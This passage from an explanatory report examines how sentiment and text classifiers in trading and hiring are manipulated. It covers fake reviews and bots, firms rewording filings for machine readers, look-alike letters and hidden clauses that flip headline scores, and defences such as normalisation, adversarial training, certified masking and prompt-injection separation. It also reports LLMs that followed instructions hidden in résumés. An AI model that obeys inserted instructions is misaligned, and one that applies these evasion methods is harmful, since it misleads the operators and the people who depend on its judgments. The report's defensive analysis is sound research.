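| Median | 0 | 0 | Nearly all changes in opinion |
| One post per account | +0.10 | +0.10 | 1,600 posts by people who post repeatedly |
| New accounts count one fifth as much | +0.14 | +0.13 | Four fifths of the weight of 1,500 posts |

The median seems to be the best defence against fake posts, but it can also hide real customers' anger, because it would stay at 0 until about 7,000 more negative posts arrived, whether fake or genuine. It would also give little protection if the genuine scores were spread evenly from −0.70 to +0.90. The 500 fakes would then pull the median from +0.10 to +0.06, almost as far as they pull the average.

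The cap works only because this attacker has few accounts. If the attacker had 500 accounts that each posted once, the cap would remove genuine posts but no fake ones, and the capped score would be +0.04, slightly worse than the plain average.

A cap also reduces the influence of some of the best-informed people. Akimitsu and Hounyo (2026), in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?*, model Twitter posts about shares as coming from three sources: specialists who post repeatedly, people who post once and partly follow the day's fads, and bots that post repeatedly with no information. Among the stocks with the most informed trading, they estimate that 14.5% of authors posting about American firms, and 17.0% of those posting about foreign firms, post more than once a day about the same stock. Neither the data vendor's totals behind these estimates nor a cap can separate the specialists from the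 bots, and a cap would also give the fads more weight.

Weighting by account history distorts the score even without an attack. In the example, new users are less happy than established ones, so weighting raises the genuine score from +0.10 to +0.14, an error nearly as large as the one the fakes caused. If the attacker used old accounts instead, the score would fall to about +0.08.

Real data show a similar gap. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analysed 13.8 million reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. About 40% were unverified, meaning Trustpilot had not linked them to a confirmed experience with the business. Unverified ratings were about one star lower than verified ones for the same company. If that gap holds for individual reviews, discarding the unverified ones would raise the average by about 0.4 stars. Some of the discarded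 reviews would be fake, but others may come from dissatisfied customers who prefer anonymity. Businesses may also invite mainly satisfied customers to leave verified reviews.

### Cracker Barrel's new logo

In August 2025, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel changed its logo and drew heavy criticism online. PeakMetrics, a company that sells social media monitoring, examined 52,000 posts on X from the first 24 hours and found signs of automation in 44.5% of them. Over the next two and a half weeks, the discussion grew to more than two million posts, and the share fell to 24%.

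PeakMetrics usually finds that 20% to 30% of posts in controversial discussions are automated, according to a trade-press report by Fantozzi (2025). By that standard, only the start of the Cracker Barrel episode was unusual. The chain's consultants estimated that fake accounts produced 32% to 37% of the critical activity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by investingLive (2025). Cyabra, another monitoring company, put the figure at 21%. These firms counted different things over different periods, and two of them sell protection against fake accounts.

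None of these firms could check its findings against a list of accounts known to be fake. Cyabra's warning signs include accounts with little history and identical talking points in many posts, but real people who join an argument and copy its slogan can show both signs. PeakMetrics' figures suggest that this happened. It reports identical phrasing in 70% of the posts calling for a boycott but signs of automation in only 49%. If both figures cover the same posts, at least a fifth of the boycott posts repeated the slogan without showing signs of automation.

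PeakMetrics also found that people started the backlash, but it did not estimate what the sentiment score would have been without the bots. Their effect on the average may have been small because the genuine posts were already hostile. For example, if genuine posts averaged −0.60 and the 44.5% of posts that were suspect averaged −0.80, the combined score would be −0.69. But the suspect posts would have increased the total number of posts by 80%. A company that tracks the volume of complaints would therefore have been misled much more than one that tracks their average tone.

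### Political opinion

Automated posts can also hide strong feelings. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) compared political tweets by bots and people in Brazil, using BotometerLite, a program that scores how likely an account is to be automated. When the researchers counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as bots, the bots' average sentiment was mildly negative and nearly flat, while people's swung sharply around political events. Mixing the two would make the public seem calmer than it was. With a threshold of 0.9, the bots' average was still close to neutral, but they had more extreme spikes than people did. How bots appear to behave therefore depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

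Asking the supposed senders is a more direct test, but it depends on their replying. An air-quality regulator in southern California received more than 20,000 emails about a proposed rule, and its security team contacted a small sample of the senders. According to Government Technology, five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The regulator drew no firm conclusion. The company behind the campaign advertises AI help with writing letters, but it is unclear how the campaign used AI, according to longform.social.

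### Paid articles about shares

Investigators who can see payments or private messages can establish much more than software that looks for suspicious patterns. In April 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged 27 people and entities over schemes that secretly paid writers to praise companies' shares. Talking Biz News' *SEC cracks down on fake news designed to pump stock prices* reports that many of the writers used pseudonyms and the articles appeared as independent analysis on sites such as Seeking Alpha.

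*Fake News*, an early version of a study of these cases, describes 171 fake articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. An undercover investigation by Rick Pearson, an industry whistleblower, provided the evidence that they were fake. In the published version, *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2023) found that the fake articles increased trading by small investors and raised prices. After the SEC exposed the fraud, those investors also traded less on legitimate articles from the same platforms, and trading volume fell by 23.5% for small firms. Fake articles can therefore make a sentiment source less useful even after its operator removes them, because fewer people act on the genuine ones.

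*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* found no evidence that people who commented on Seeking Alpha could recognise the fake articles, and the site's editors did only modestly better. Machine-learning programs could identify them, but the articles date from before LLMs made fluent writing easy to produce. Programs that recognise the fakes the SEC found may also miss ones it overlooked.

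A study of 125,475 articles on such sites found that fake news writers publish more in the days before a company announces its results, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). Investors are paying attention then but have little reliable information, and the fakes lose their influence once the results are out.

Coordinated accounts can do the same with short posts. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) searched for accounts that posted in sync about 25 cryptocurrencies vulnerable to "pump and dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up an asset and then sell it. Synchronised posting is good evidence of coordination, but it does not prove fraud or show that the price moved.

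Flooding a platform with posts can also distort measures of attention, even when the posts express no opinion. *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) found large groups of bots that mentioned many obscure stocks alongside a few famous ones. The paper suggests that a trading system that treats frequent mentions as a sign of interest could buy the obscure stocks, but it does not report a case of this happening.

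### Reviews and LLMs

*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes how sellers on Amazon and businesses on Google Maps recruit people, often through Facebook, to write fake five-star reviews in exchange for free products or commissions. Specialised websites organise similar work by people or bots. A reviewer who receives a free product may have a real purchase on record, so checking for a purchase might not expose the arrangement.

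*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) found that neither people nor machines could distinguish LLM-written fake product reviews from real ones. This makes the fakes hard to count, so Lerman and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of them in how reviews changed just after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices.

They identified ten such dates in 2023 and 2024 and compared the seven days before each with the seven days after. Verified reviews served as the control group, on the assumption that their authors are much less likely to use LLMs to generate fakes. The calculation is

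effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before).

Comparing unverified reviews with verified ones cancels out anything that affected both equally, such as a bad week for deliveries. The share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by 0.017 stars. The change was greatest three to five days after the event and followed new models rather than price cuts.

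Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses used the new models to attack competitors. The timing supports a link with LLMs, but nobody has shown that any of the reviews in the data were machine-written. Honest customers may also have used a new model to write complaints they would not otherwise have posted. The researchers expected the similarity between reviews to change if LLMs wrote more of them, but they found no significant change.

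The measured effect is also small. If it applies to individual reviews, it means roughly 1,900 extra one-star reviews across ten weeks and more than 72,000 companies. Total LLM use could be much larger, because the method detects only the change after each event. Trustpilot had also already removed the reviews it identified as fake, about 6% of reviews a year. That filtering may also explain why the remaining activity looks negative, if Trustpilot is better at catching businesses that praise themselves.

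A business can also improve its score by removing genuine criticism. In the earlier example, deleting 500 real posts that score −0.90 would raise the average from +0.10 to about +0.15. Checks for fake posts would not detect this, because every remaining post may be real. In November 2026, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews, according to Newsroom America (2026). The settlement also covered shipping promises and other matters, so the sum does not measure the harm from the missing reviews.

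### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies also adjust their wording to suit the software that scores it. The best evidence comes from the annual and quarterly reports that American companies must file. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened after 2011, when two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Investors widely adopted the list in their programs.

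The researchers estimated how many machines read each company's filings by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched documents in bulk. They then compared the Loughran–McDonald list with an older, general-purpose Harvard list, which was not designed for finance. Their comparison amounts to

effect = (change in LM words − change in Harvard words) at companies with many machine readers − the same difference at companies with few.

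Companies with more machine readers cut back on the Loughran–McDonald words but not on the Harvard ones. If companies had simply had less bad news after the financial crisis, words from both lists should have become rarer. For each standard-deviation increase in machine downloads, negative words on the Loughran–McDonald list fell by about one per thousand words of text, or 5% of their usual frequency. The words that companies avoided most included "restructuring", "termination" and "restatement". Until 2011, the companies with the most and fewest machine readers had followed similar trends, so the later gap is less likely to have started before then.

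The evidence for cause and effect is strong but incomplete. Companies did not get machine readers at random, and those with many may differ in other ways that began to matter around 2011. The list had also circulated as a draft since 2009, so the publication date does not cleanly separate the periods before and after it became available. Human analysts could have learned from it too. "Restatement" also describes a real event, the correction of earlier accounts, so a company with fewer restatements would use the word less. Cao and colleagues controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced changes of chief executive, and the result held.

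Two further patterns are consistent with companies adjusting their wording deliberately. Companies about to raise money avoided the negative words more, while those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. The researchers also repeated the test with BERT, which Google released in 2018. After the release, companies whose shareholders were better equipped to use AI reduced the share of sentences that BERT scores as negative. That test ends in 2019, so it covers only a short period.

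Some of the adaptation was helpful, because companies with more machine readers also produced filings that software could process more easily. This makes the facts easier to find without changing them, but choosing milder words for the same bad news is gaming. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) recommends holding companies accountable for whether their tone matches their figures, which can't be checked by counting words alone.

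The Loughran–McDonald score became a weaker predictor of share returns after 2011. Companies' changes in wording may have contributed, but predictors of returns often weaken once researchers publish them, because investors start trading on them.

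## What can manipulated text cost a trading system?

In the most detailed simulation so far, altering one day's headlines about one company cost a trading system three to four percentage points of return on average, and nearly all its profit in the worst case. The simulation replays historical prices, so it measures the system's losses but can't show whether the altered headlines could move a market.

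### How a sentiment score becomes a trade

The system that Rizvani and colleagues built trades the shares of ten large American companies and makes at most one decision per company per day. A neural network forecasts the next day's price from the previous 50 days of prices and trading volumes. The forecast enters the trading rule as an expected return:

Δ = (forecast price − today's price) / today's price.

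FinBERT scores each headline about the company from −1 to 1. The system averages the scores for each day, then averages the last seven days to get a smoother score, *s*. It combines the two signals into one number:

Σ = *w*ₚ × Δ + *w*ₙ × *s*,

where the weights *w*ₚ (for the price forecast) and *w*ₙ (for the news) add up to 1. If Σ is above a set threshold, the system buys. If it is below the negative of that threshold, the system sells short, which is a bet that the price will fall. Otherwise it holds cash.

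Suppose the weights are 0.9 for the forecast and 0.1 for the news score, and the threshold is 0.03 (all invented figures). With a forecast rise of 2% and a news score of +0.30, Σ is 0.018 + 0.030 = 0.048, so the system buys. On 1 August 2024, a hidden clause changed the average score of nine real NVIDIA headlines from +0.50 to −0.89, which lowers the seven-day average by 0.20. In the example, the news score would fall to +0.10 and Σ to 0.028, below the threshold, so the system would not buy. The altered day stays in the average for a week, so it can affect seven days of decisions.

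### One altered day in 14 months

The simulation started with $1 million and ran from February 2024 to April 2025. Trading on the price forecast alone returned 7.9%, and adding headlines raised the return to 19.22%. The researchers then altered every headline about one company on one day and replayed the whole period. They repeated this for each company and each day with news, about 8,000 runs in total. Some runs used look-alike letters and others used a hidden clause.

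Unlike the hidden clause, which reverses the news, look-alike letters make the system ignore it. The system must identify the company before it can use a headline's score, so it ignores the headline if the model doesn't recognise the altered name. The model matched eight of the nine headlines from 1 August to NVIDIA before the change and none after it, although their sentiment scores barely changed.

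| Result with FinBERT | Look-alike letters | Hidden clause |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

In the first column, "misread" means not matched to the right company; in the second, it means scored with the opposite sentiment. The paper's introduction gives 67% for the second figure. Its abstract describes the 17.7 points as a loss of annual return, but the simulation measured the return over 14 months.

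An average look-alike attack cost the system about $36,700. The system still earned about 15.5%, so its owner would have little reason to suspect an attack. In the worst case, altered Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 reduced the return to about 1.5%. But an attack could also raise the return, as altered NVIDIA headlines did the next day, by 4.58 points.

Those two extremes fell on consecutive days in the first month of the test. An early change can affect more of the later trades, because each altered trade leaves the system with different money and shares for the next one. Much of the 17.7 points may therefore come from how later trades happened to turn out.

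The average loss may also reflect this system more than trading systems in general. An unmatched headline has the same effect as a missing one, so a one-day gap in the news about one company should also cause a loss of about 3.67 points. A fund that lost that much from a brief gap in its data would be unusually fragile. If the original 19.22% was partly luck, almost any disturbance would tend to lower it. Randomly removing headlines and randomly altering their scores would show how much of the loss depends on the attack. Rizvani and colleagues say that real systems may behave differently and do not claim that their results apply generally.

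### Results with other models

The researchers also tested nine other models in place of FinBERT. The middle columns below show the average size of the change in return, in percentage points, regardless of direction.

| Model | Return without an attack | Look-alike letters | Hidden clause | Worst case of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.8% | 0.5 | 0.7 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 2.1 | −7.6 |
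| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 2.6 | 2.7 | −10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 3.5 | 3.6 | −14.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.2% | 3.8 | 3.9 | −15.4 |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 4.0 | 4.1 | −16.3 |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 4.5 | 3.2 | −17.7 |

o3 was the hardest to fool but earned 2.4 points less than FinBERT when nobody attacked. If that gap reflects a real difference in skill, switching to o3 would pay only if the chance of a look-alike attack during the 14 months were above about three in four.

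Some results in the comparison between models are unexplained. For all nine replacements, the share of days on which look-alike letters affected the system equals the fall in the model's matching accuracy, to one decimal place. One figure counts days and the other counts headlines, so they should not agree so exactly. The hidden clause reversed 86% of o3 Pro's verdicts and 46% of GPT-4o-mini's, yet it changed returns more with GPT-4o-mini (3.6 points) than with o3 Pro (2.4 points). The results for FinBERT are more detailed and deserve more weight.

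### Would altered headlines reach the model?

These manipulations could reach a trading system that collects its own news from websites. Rizvani and colleagues tested four popular tools for extracting text from web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept the hidden clause, while newspaper3k removed it. None of the four converts look-alike letters to ordinary ones by default, but a small filter that the researchers wrote for their own set of letters stopped that attack every time. The researchers also judged three trading platforms, Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, to be vulnerable because they do little to clean incoming web text. They warned the platforms' maintainers in September 2025.

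Many firms buy their news from data providers. In the researchers' survey of 27 finance professionals, 16 said providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news used in analysis or trading. The researchers do not know whether these providers clean the text, but they consider an attack inside one unlikely. All but three respondents found it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause a wrong trade. That question covered ordinary false news as well as hidden text, so the answers are weak evidence that hidden text could cause one.

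### One changed word in a repost

An attacker can post on social media without the access needed to edit a news headline. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested an attack that reposts a genuine tweet about a company with one word replaced by a near-synonym. In their example, changing "filled in" to "exercised in" switched the model's prediction from a rise in the stock price to a fall. The attack adds a single post and relies on its wording rather than on flooding the platform.

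In one study, researchers attacked three models that predict share prices from tweets and past prices, using data on 88 companies from 2014 to 2016. The better of their two methods for choosing text changes altered 16% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct, compared with 5% to 12% for random changes. Changing more words or tweets made the attack only slightly more effective.

In a trading simulation that began with $10,000, the attack increased the loss by $3,200, or 32% of the starting sum, over about two years. The reported figures are 75% and 43%, apparently the shares of the money left without and with the attack. If so, the strategy lost a quarter of its money even without the attack, and few investors would have kept using it.

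The attacker also had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. It used the model's internal calculations to find the best word, and the success rates cover only predictions that later proved correct, which nobody can identify in advance. The result shows that one odd word can change a fragile model's prediction, but the $3,200 is a poor guide to what a real investor would lose.

### Financial classifiers and their different mistakes

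Later attacks fool financial classifiers much more often. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ChameleonAttack, which adds text to the original in two stages. It first uses the target model's internal calculations to find a string of tokens that changes the model's output. The string may be gibberish, so a second model turns it into fluent text.

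The paper's headline success rate of 93.4% is its highest single result and applies only to positive tweets scored by FinBERT. In every category of text, the attack succeeded at least 91% of the time against FinBERT and 84% to 87% of the time against RoBERTa. TextFooler, which only swaps words, succeeded 6% to 9% of the time against FinBERT. Financial sentences are short, so TextFooler has few words to change.

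Adding a fluent clause can change what a sentence says, although Liu and colleagues describe the attack as preserving meaning. If someone adds "although orders have collapsed" to a report of higher profits, a more negative score is correct. The 93.4% therefore shows how easily added text can change FinBERT's score, but it may overstate how often FinBERT scores that text incorrectly.

Paraphrases are a better test because they replace the sentence and add no new claim. *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024) used GPT-4o to reword financial sentences without changing their facts or sentiment. The 2026 version of *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means* (Johnsen) describes the method. GPT-4o wrote 25 paraphrases of each sentence. The program then chose those that GPT-4o rated as close to the original but the target model rated as different. FinBERT's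 accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% on the dataset used to train it, and FinGPT's fell from 99.2% to 78.5%.

Many of the errors came from single words. A company is doing better whether its net loss "narrowed" or "fell", but FinBERT treated "fell" as bad news. Johnsen calls the method a black-box attack, which needs no access to the model's internals. The paper's own abstract calls it white-box, which fits better because the program uses the target model's internal measure of similarity.

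The two models also made different errors under attack. FinBERT often switched from positive to negative, while FinGPT mostly switched to neutral. On two other datasets, about 35% of FinGPT's positive labels became neutral under attack, and fewer than 11% became negative. Under a rule like the one above, a headline mislabelled as neutral has no influence, while a positive headline mislabelled as negative counts towards the wrong trade. Johnsen argues that FinGPT is therefore the safer model for a trader.

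That advantage seems to apply only to paraphrases. When Rizvani and colleagues added a hidden clause about losses, FinGPT's sentiment reversed for 84% of headlines, compared with 66% for FinBERT. The hidden clause adds new cues instead of removing the ones FinGPT relies on, as a paraphrase does.

### From a wrong label to a market price

Later steps in a trading system can keep a wrong label from costing a fund much money. The price forecast may outweigh the label, or the fund may already hold the position the label recommends. If the label does change a trade, a position limit caps the loss. For example, if a fund may put at most 2% of its money into one company, and an attack makes it hold shares that fall by 5%, it loses at most 0.1% of its money.

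Moving the market price is harder still. Billions of dollars' worth of a large company's shares may trade each day, and one fund's mistaken order is a small part of that. If the order does push the price down, traders who read the headline correctly can buy at a discount, which pushes the price back up. This is especially likely when the edits are invisible, because people and more robust models still read the headline correctly. None of the simulations includes this effect, since they all use past prices that the simulated trades cannot change.

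A plainly worded false report is more dangerous because it can deceive both people and machines. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested such reports on an LLM that chose whether to buy, sell or hold 15 American shares. Fabricated news and market signals changed its decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for inserted instructions. A short report that the chief executive had been arrested changed its decision on all 15 shares every time. In a test on one share, the same claim had no effect without its named source or its note of urgency. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45% of a smaller set of tests.

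The financial damage was much less dramatic. The attacker could choose the direction of the trades but not whether they made money. A single fake item left a $10,000 account $30 to $125 better off on average, because ordinary price movements mattered more than one forced trade. Repeating optimistic fakes throughout a two-month test left the account $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one share rose, while repeating pessimistic ones cost it $309.

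These results make the three-to-four-point average from the headline simulation look high, though the two systems and test periods differ. Each fake item led the agent to place about $16,000 of orders, so a market-wide attack that triggered $100 million of orders would need about 6,250 such accounts acting together. Wang and Saxena argue that many agents could react alike because they read the same feeds and use similar models. Nobody has published a count of such agents.

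### Two false reports that moved the market

The false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account on 23 April 2013 briefly took $136.5 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (Firstpost, 2013), a Reuters story. The timing suggests that automated trading, which people in the market blamed for the fall, played a more limited role. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) reports an analysis by Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who found that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs react within milliseconds, so Hunsader thinks people traded first and programs then joined the selling.

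This is plausible but not conclusive, because a program that waited for other accounts to repeat the news could also have taken 15 seconds. Hunsader also found that 20% of trading volume vanished within 20 seconds. If the programs that normally buy and sell withdrew, they could have made the fall steeper without reading the tweet. R&D World, describing a study of the crash, says nobody knows for sure what caused it.

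The second case began with a misreported interview. On 7 April 2025, Fox News asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether Trump would consider pausing new tariffs for 90 days. Hassett replied that the president would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) traces what followed. At around 10:11, an X account with about 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. A minute later, traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. An account with more than 850,000 followers then repeated the claim, CNBC showed it in a banner, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. The White House denied the claim, and shares fell back.

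Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. That window starts three minutes before the first known post, so the false report may not explain all the movement. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) describes an 8% swing in about half an hour. MacDailyNews' *Wild stock swings amplified by headline-driven algorithmic trading bots, thin liquidity* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg News, reports that programs reacting to headlines amplified the move when even fairly modest orders could shift prices. The cheering shows that people reacted too, and none of these reports measures how much of the trading was automated.

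Both cases show that false text can move a whole market within minutes, but neither involved adversarial wording. Xie and colleagues make the same point about the 2013 tweet. A sentiment model that scored explosions at the White House as bad news, or a pause in tariffs as good news, would have classified the text correctly. In 2025, a system that accepted only established news agencies would still have received the tariff story from Reuters. A system that required two sources could also have accepted the story by counting Reuters and CNBC separately, although Reuters was only repeating CNBC.

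## Which technical defences hold up against an attacker who adapts?

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Two defences can offer a guarantee against such an attacker, within narrow limits. Cleaning the input removes the kinds of characters and hidden text it is designed to catch. Classifying randomly masked copies of a text and taking a vote on the results protects against changes to a few words. Defences that depend on a model's training or judgment offer no guarantee, and adaptive attacks have broken most of those that researchers tested against them.

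### Cleaning the input

A cleaning program replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones and deletes invisible characters before the text reaches the classifier. If *N* is the cleaning step, *x* the original text and *x′* the altered one, the defence works whenever

*N*(*x′*) = *N*(*x*),

because the classifier then receives the same text in both cases. Knowing the replacement table does not help an attacker, who has to find a character that it omits. This is why the filter that Rizvani and colleagues wrote for their own set of letters stopped every look-alike attack in their test, and also why that result says little about other letters.

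Standard Unicode normalisation reverses only some of the character substitutions attackers use to disguise words. It merges variants of the same letter, such as full-width and ordinary forms, but leaves the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" separate because they are different letters. An operator therefore also needs a table of look-alikes. Converting every Cyrillic "о" would corrupt Russian names. Converting only words that mix alphabets avoids most of this harm, but misses short words spelled entirely in look-alikes. Deleting every zero-width character would also damage Persian and Hindi text, which uses some of them to control how letters join. Cleaning text in these ways takes almost no computing time, but it does not counter synonyms or paraphrases.

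A program can screen out hidden text by applying rules about size and colour, or by turning the page into an image and reading the text from the image. An applicant who knows the rules can format hidden text so that it just passes them. Reading the image is harder to get around because text that leaves no mark on the page never reaches the scorer. Very faint text might still get through if the software can read it and a person cannot.

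The hireEZ detectors use the page's appearance to flag applicants, but an employer could instead score only the text visible in an image of the page and ignore the rest of the file. Nobody would then have to decide whether white text was a trick or a leftover from a template, and no honest applicant would be penalised for it. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach, so the number of reading errors it would introduce is unknown. Their image comparison had timeouts on long résumés, so they suggest comparing page by page and stopping at the first suspicious difference, which could require more calls to the model.

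### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a model altered texts with their correct labels, so that it learns to give the same answer despite the changes. Ideally, training would find the settings *θ* that minimise the average of

max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of loss(*f*(*x′*; *θ*), *y*),

where *y* is the correct label and *S*(*x*) is the set of texts an attacker could make from *x*. For each training text, the model would learn from the alteration that harms it most.

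No program can search all of *S*(*x*), because even a short sentence has an enormous number of possible rewordings. Developers therefore train the model against one attack program with one list of synonyms, and it learns to resist the kinds of changes that program makes. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, measured how well such models resist three attacks on a news-sorting task. Two of the attacks, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, substitute words, and the third, DeepWordBug, misspells them. FreeLB is a form of adversarial training that alters the numbers representing each word instead of the word itself.

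| Defence | TextFooler success | BERT-ATTACK success | DeepWordBug success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72% | 65% |
| Altered texts added to training | 75% | 58% | 47% |
| FreeLB | 74% | 70% | 53% |
| Random masking | 40% | 54% | 36% |

Adding altered texts helped against all three attacks, but at least 47% of attempts still succeeded. The benefit was smaller on short film reviews, where TextFooler's success rate fell only from 94% to 90% and the model's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by about three percentage points.

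Research on images found the same problem years earlier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that training on a fixed set of attacks has repeatedly failed against new ones. Models became meaningfully robust only when training kept generating new attacks against the current model, and only against the range of attacks used in training. AdStyle and RADAR apply a similar idea to detecting false news and probably have the same limit.

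### Certified robustness through random masking

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change a verdict, however skilled the attacker is.

The method that Zeng and colleagues propose makes many copies of a text and hides most of the words in each at random. A classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the verdict. Suppose that the text has *L* words, each copy keeps *k* of them, and an attacker has replaced *r*. There are C(*L*, *k*) ways to choose the words to keep, and C(*L* − *r*, *k*) of them avoid every replaced word. A copy therefore contains at least one replaced word with probability

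Δ = 1 − C(*L* − *r*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*).

Copies without a replaced word are identical before and after the attack, so their labels cannot change. At worst, every other copy switches from the correct label to the wrong one, which lowers the correct label's share of the vote by Δ, the fraction of copies that contain a replaced word. With two possible labels, the attack cannot change the verdict if the correct label's share was above 1/2 + Δ before the attack.

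For a text of 50 words with five kept and two replaced,

Δ = 1 − (45 × 44) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.19,

so the verdict needs more than 69% of the vote. With six replaced words, it needs almost 99%. With seven, Δ is above one half, and not even a unanimous vote is enough.

Hiding more words protects against more replacements but gives the classifier less to work with. On the news task, Zeng and colleagues could certify at least half the articles against any five replacements when they hid 90% of the words, but accuracy was 91%, compared with 96% when they hid 40%. On film reviews, certifying half the texts against two replacements required lowering accuracy from 92% to about 83%. A short review may contain only one or two words that reveal the writer's opinion, and heavy masking usually hides them.

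These figures are somewhat optimistic. Zeng and colleagues replace Δ with a smaller penalty, β × Δ, where β is the share of affected copies that had the correct label before the attack. They estimate β from words chosen at random, but an attacker would choose the words that matter most, for which β can be close to 1. For a 44-word article with four words kept and five replaced, certification requires 89% of the vote with the full penalty and about 83% with the smaller one. An article between those two figures is certified under the smaller penalty, but a well-chosen attack might still change its label.

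Masking also made ordinary attacks less successful, as the table shows, but part of that gain may disappear against an attacker who adapts. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked model resisted attacks best with a single masked copy and became more vulnerable as it used more. The paper concludes that the randomness mostly disrupts the attack program's search. An attacker could undo much of that disruption by averaging over repeated queries. Zeng and colleagues also found that voting can disrupt attacks that rely on small changes in a model's confidence.

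#### Longer texts, rankings and LLMs

Masking's guarantee holds only if the attacker replaces words without adding or removing any. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at random instead, which extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions. It deletes a larger share of longer texts, so that about the same number of words remains in each. In tests that included film reviews and unreliable news, the guarantee covered on average over 50% more edits than with earlier methods, and accuracy fell by at most two points.

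They also report that the typical guarantee covered up to 10³⁰ times as many altered texts. For a text of 300 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million.

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts masking to programs that rank search results, a task similar to ranking candidates. The method cut one attack's success rate from 57.4% to 16.7% and reduced ranking quality by only 1% to 2%. These measured results are more reliable than the paper's certificate, because its proof appears to understate the attacker's possible gain by multiplying it by an extra factor close to zero.

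*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to GPT-3.5 without access to the model's internals. It reports certificates covering an average of 1.6 words on film reviews and 3.5 on news, using 1,000 altered copies of each text. These certificates are also doubtful. The method replaces each hidden word with a synonym, so a word the attacker changed can still influence copies that should exclude it. An LLM also shortens the text first. The guarantee covers only the shortened version, but an attacker could influence what the LLM removes.

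#### Why a certificate does not cover paraphrase

A certificate covers only a limited number of changed words, but a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. If an attacker replaces 25 words in the 50-word example, Δ is about 0.97, far above the limit of one half. Even ordinary word substitution can change more words than a certificate covers. On the news-sorting task, TextFooler changed about twice as many as the typical certificate covered (22% against 11%). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a substitute for measuring whether the meaning has survived.

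The guarantee also covers changes that should alter the verdict. If a sentiment model is certified against any single-word replacement in "profit rose sharply", it must give the same score to "profit fell sharply". Certificates are therefore most useful for texts that spread the evidence over many words, and least useful for headlines.

Cost is another obstacle. Zeng and colleagues ran their classifier 1,000 times to choose each verdict and 5,000 times to certify it. This is affordable with a small classifier on the operator's own computer, but at a hypothetical tenth of a cent per run, an LLM would cost $6 per text.

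### Separating instructions from data

To resist prompt injection, an LLM has to treat the operator's words as instructions and the document's words only as material to judge. Developers try to achieve this through formatting and training.

The simplest formatting defence puts markers around the document and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. A stronger version, called Spotlighting, marks the whole document, for example by replacing every space with an unusual symbol. Roy and colleagues tested several versions against instructions placed at the top, middle and end of résumés, and the benefit varied by model. A warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better when the researchers also replaced the spaces, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the inserted instructions. The paper reports a sharp overall drop in compliance,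 but the drop did not occur in every model, so an employer would need to test the one it uses.

Training can teach a model to use these boundaries. StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate channels and trains the model to ignore instructions inserted in the data. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that follows the operator over the one that follows the inserted instruction. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks sources by authority, so the developer's instructions override the user's, and both override text from a web page or file. FIDS, from the résumé experiment, is a similar defence.

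These methods add little cost once the model is trained, but an employer that rents a closed model cannot carry out the training itself.

#### Fixed fields

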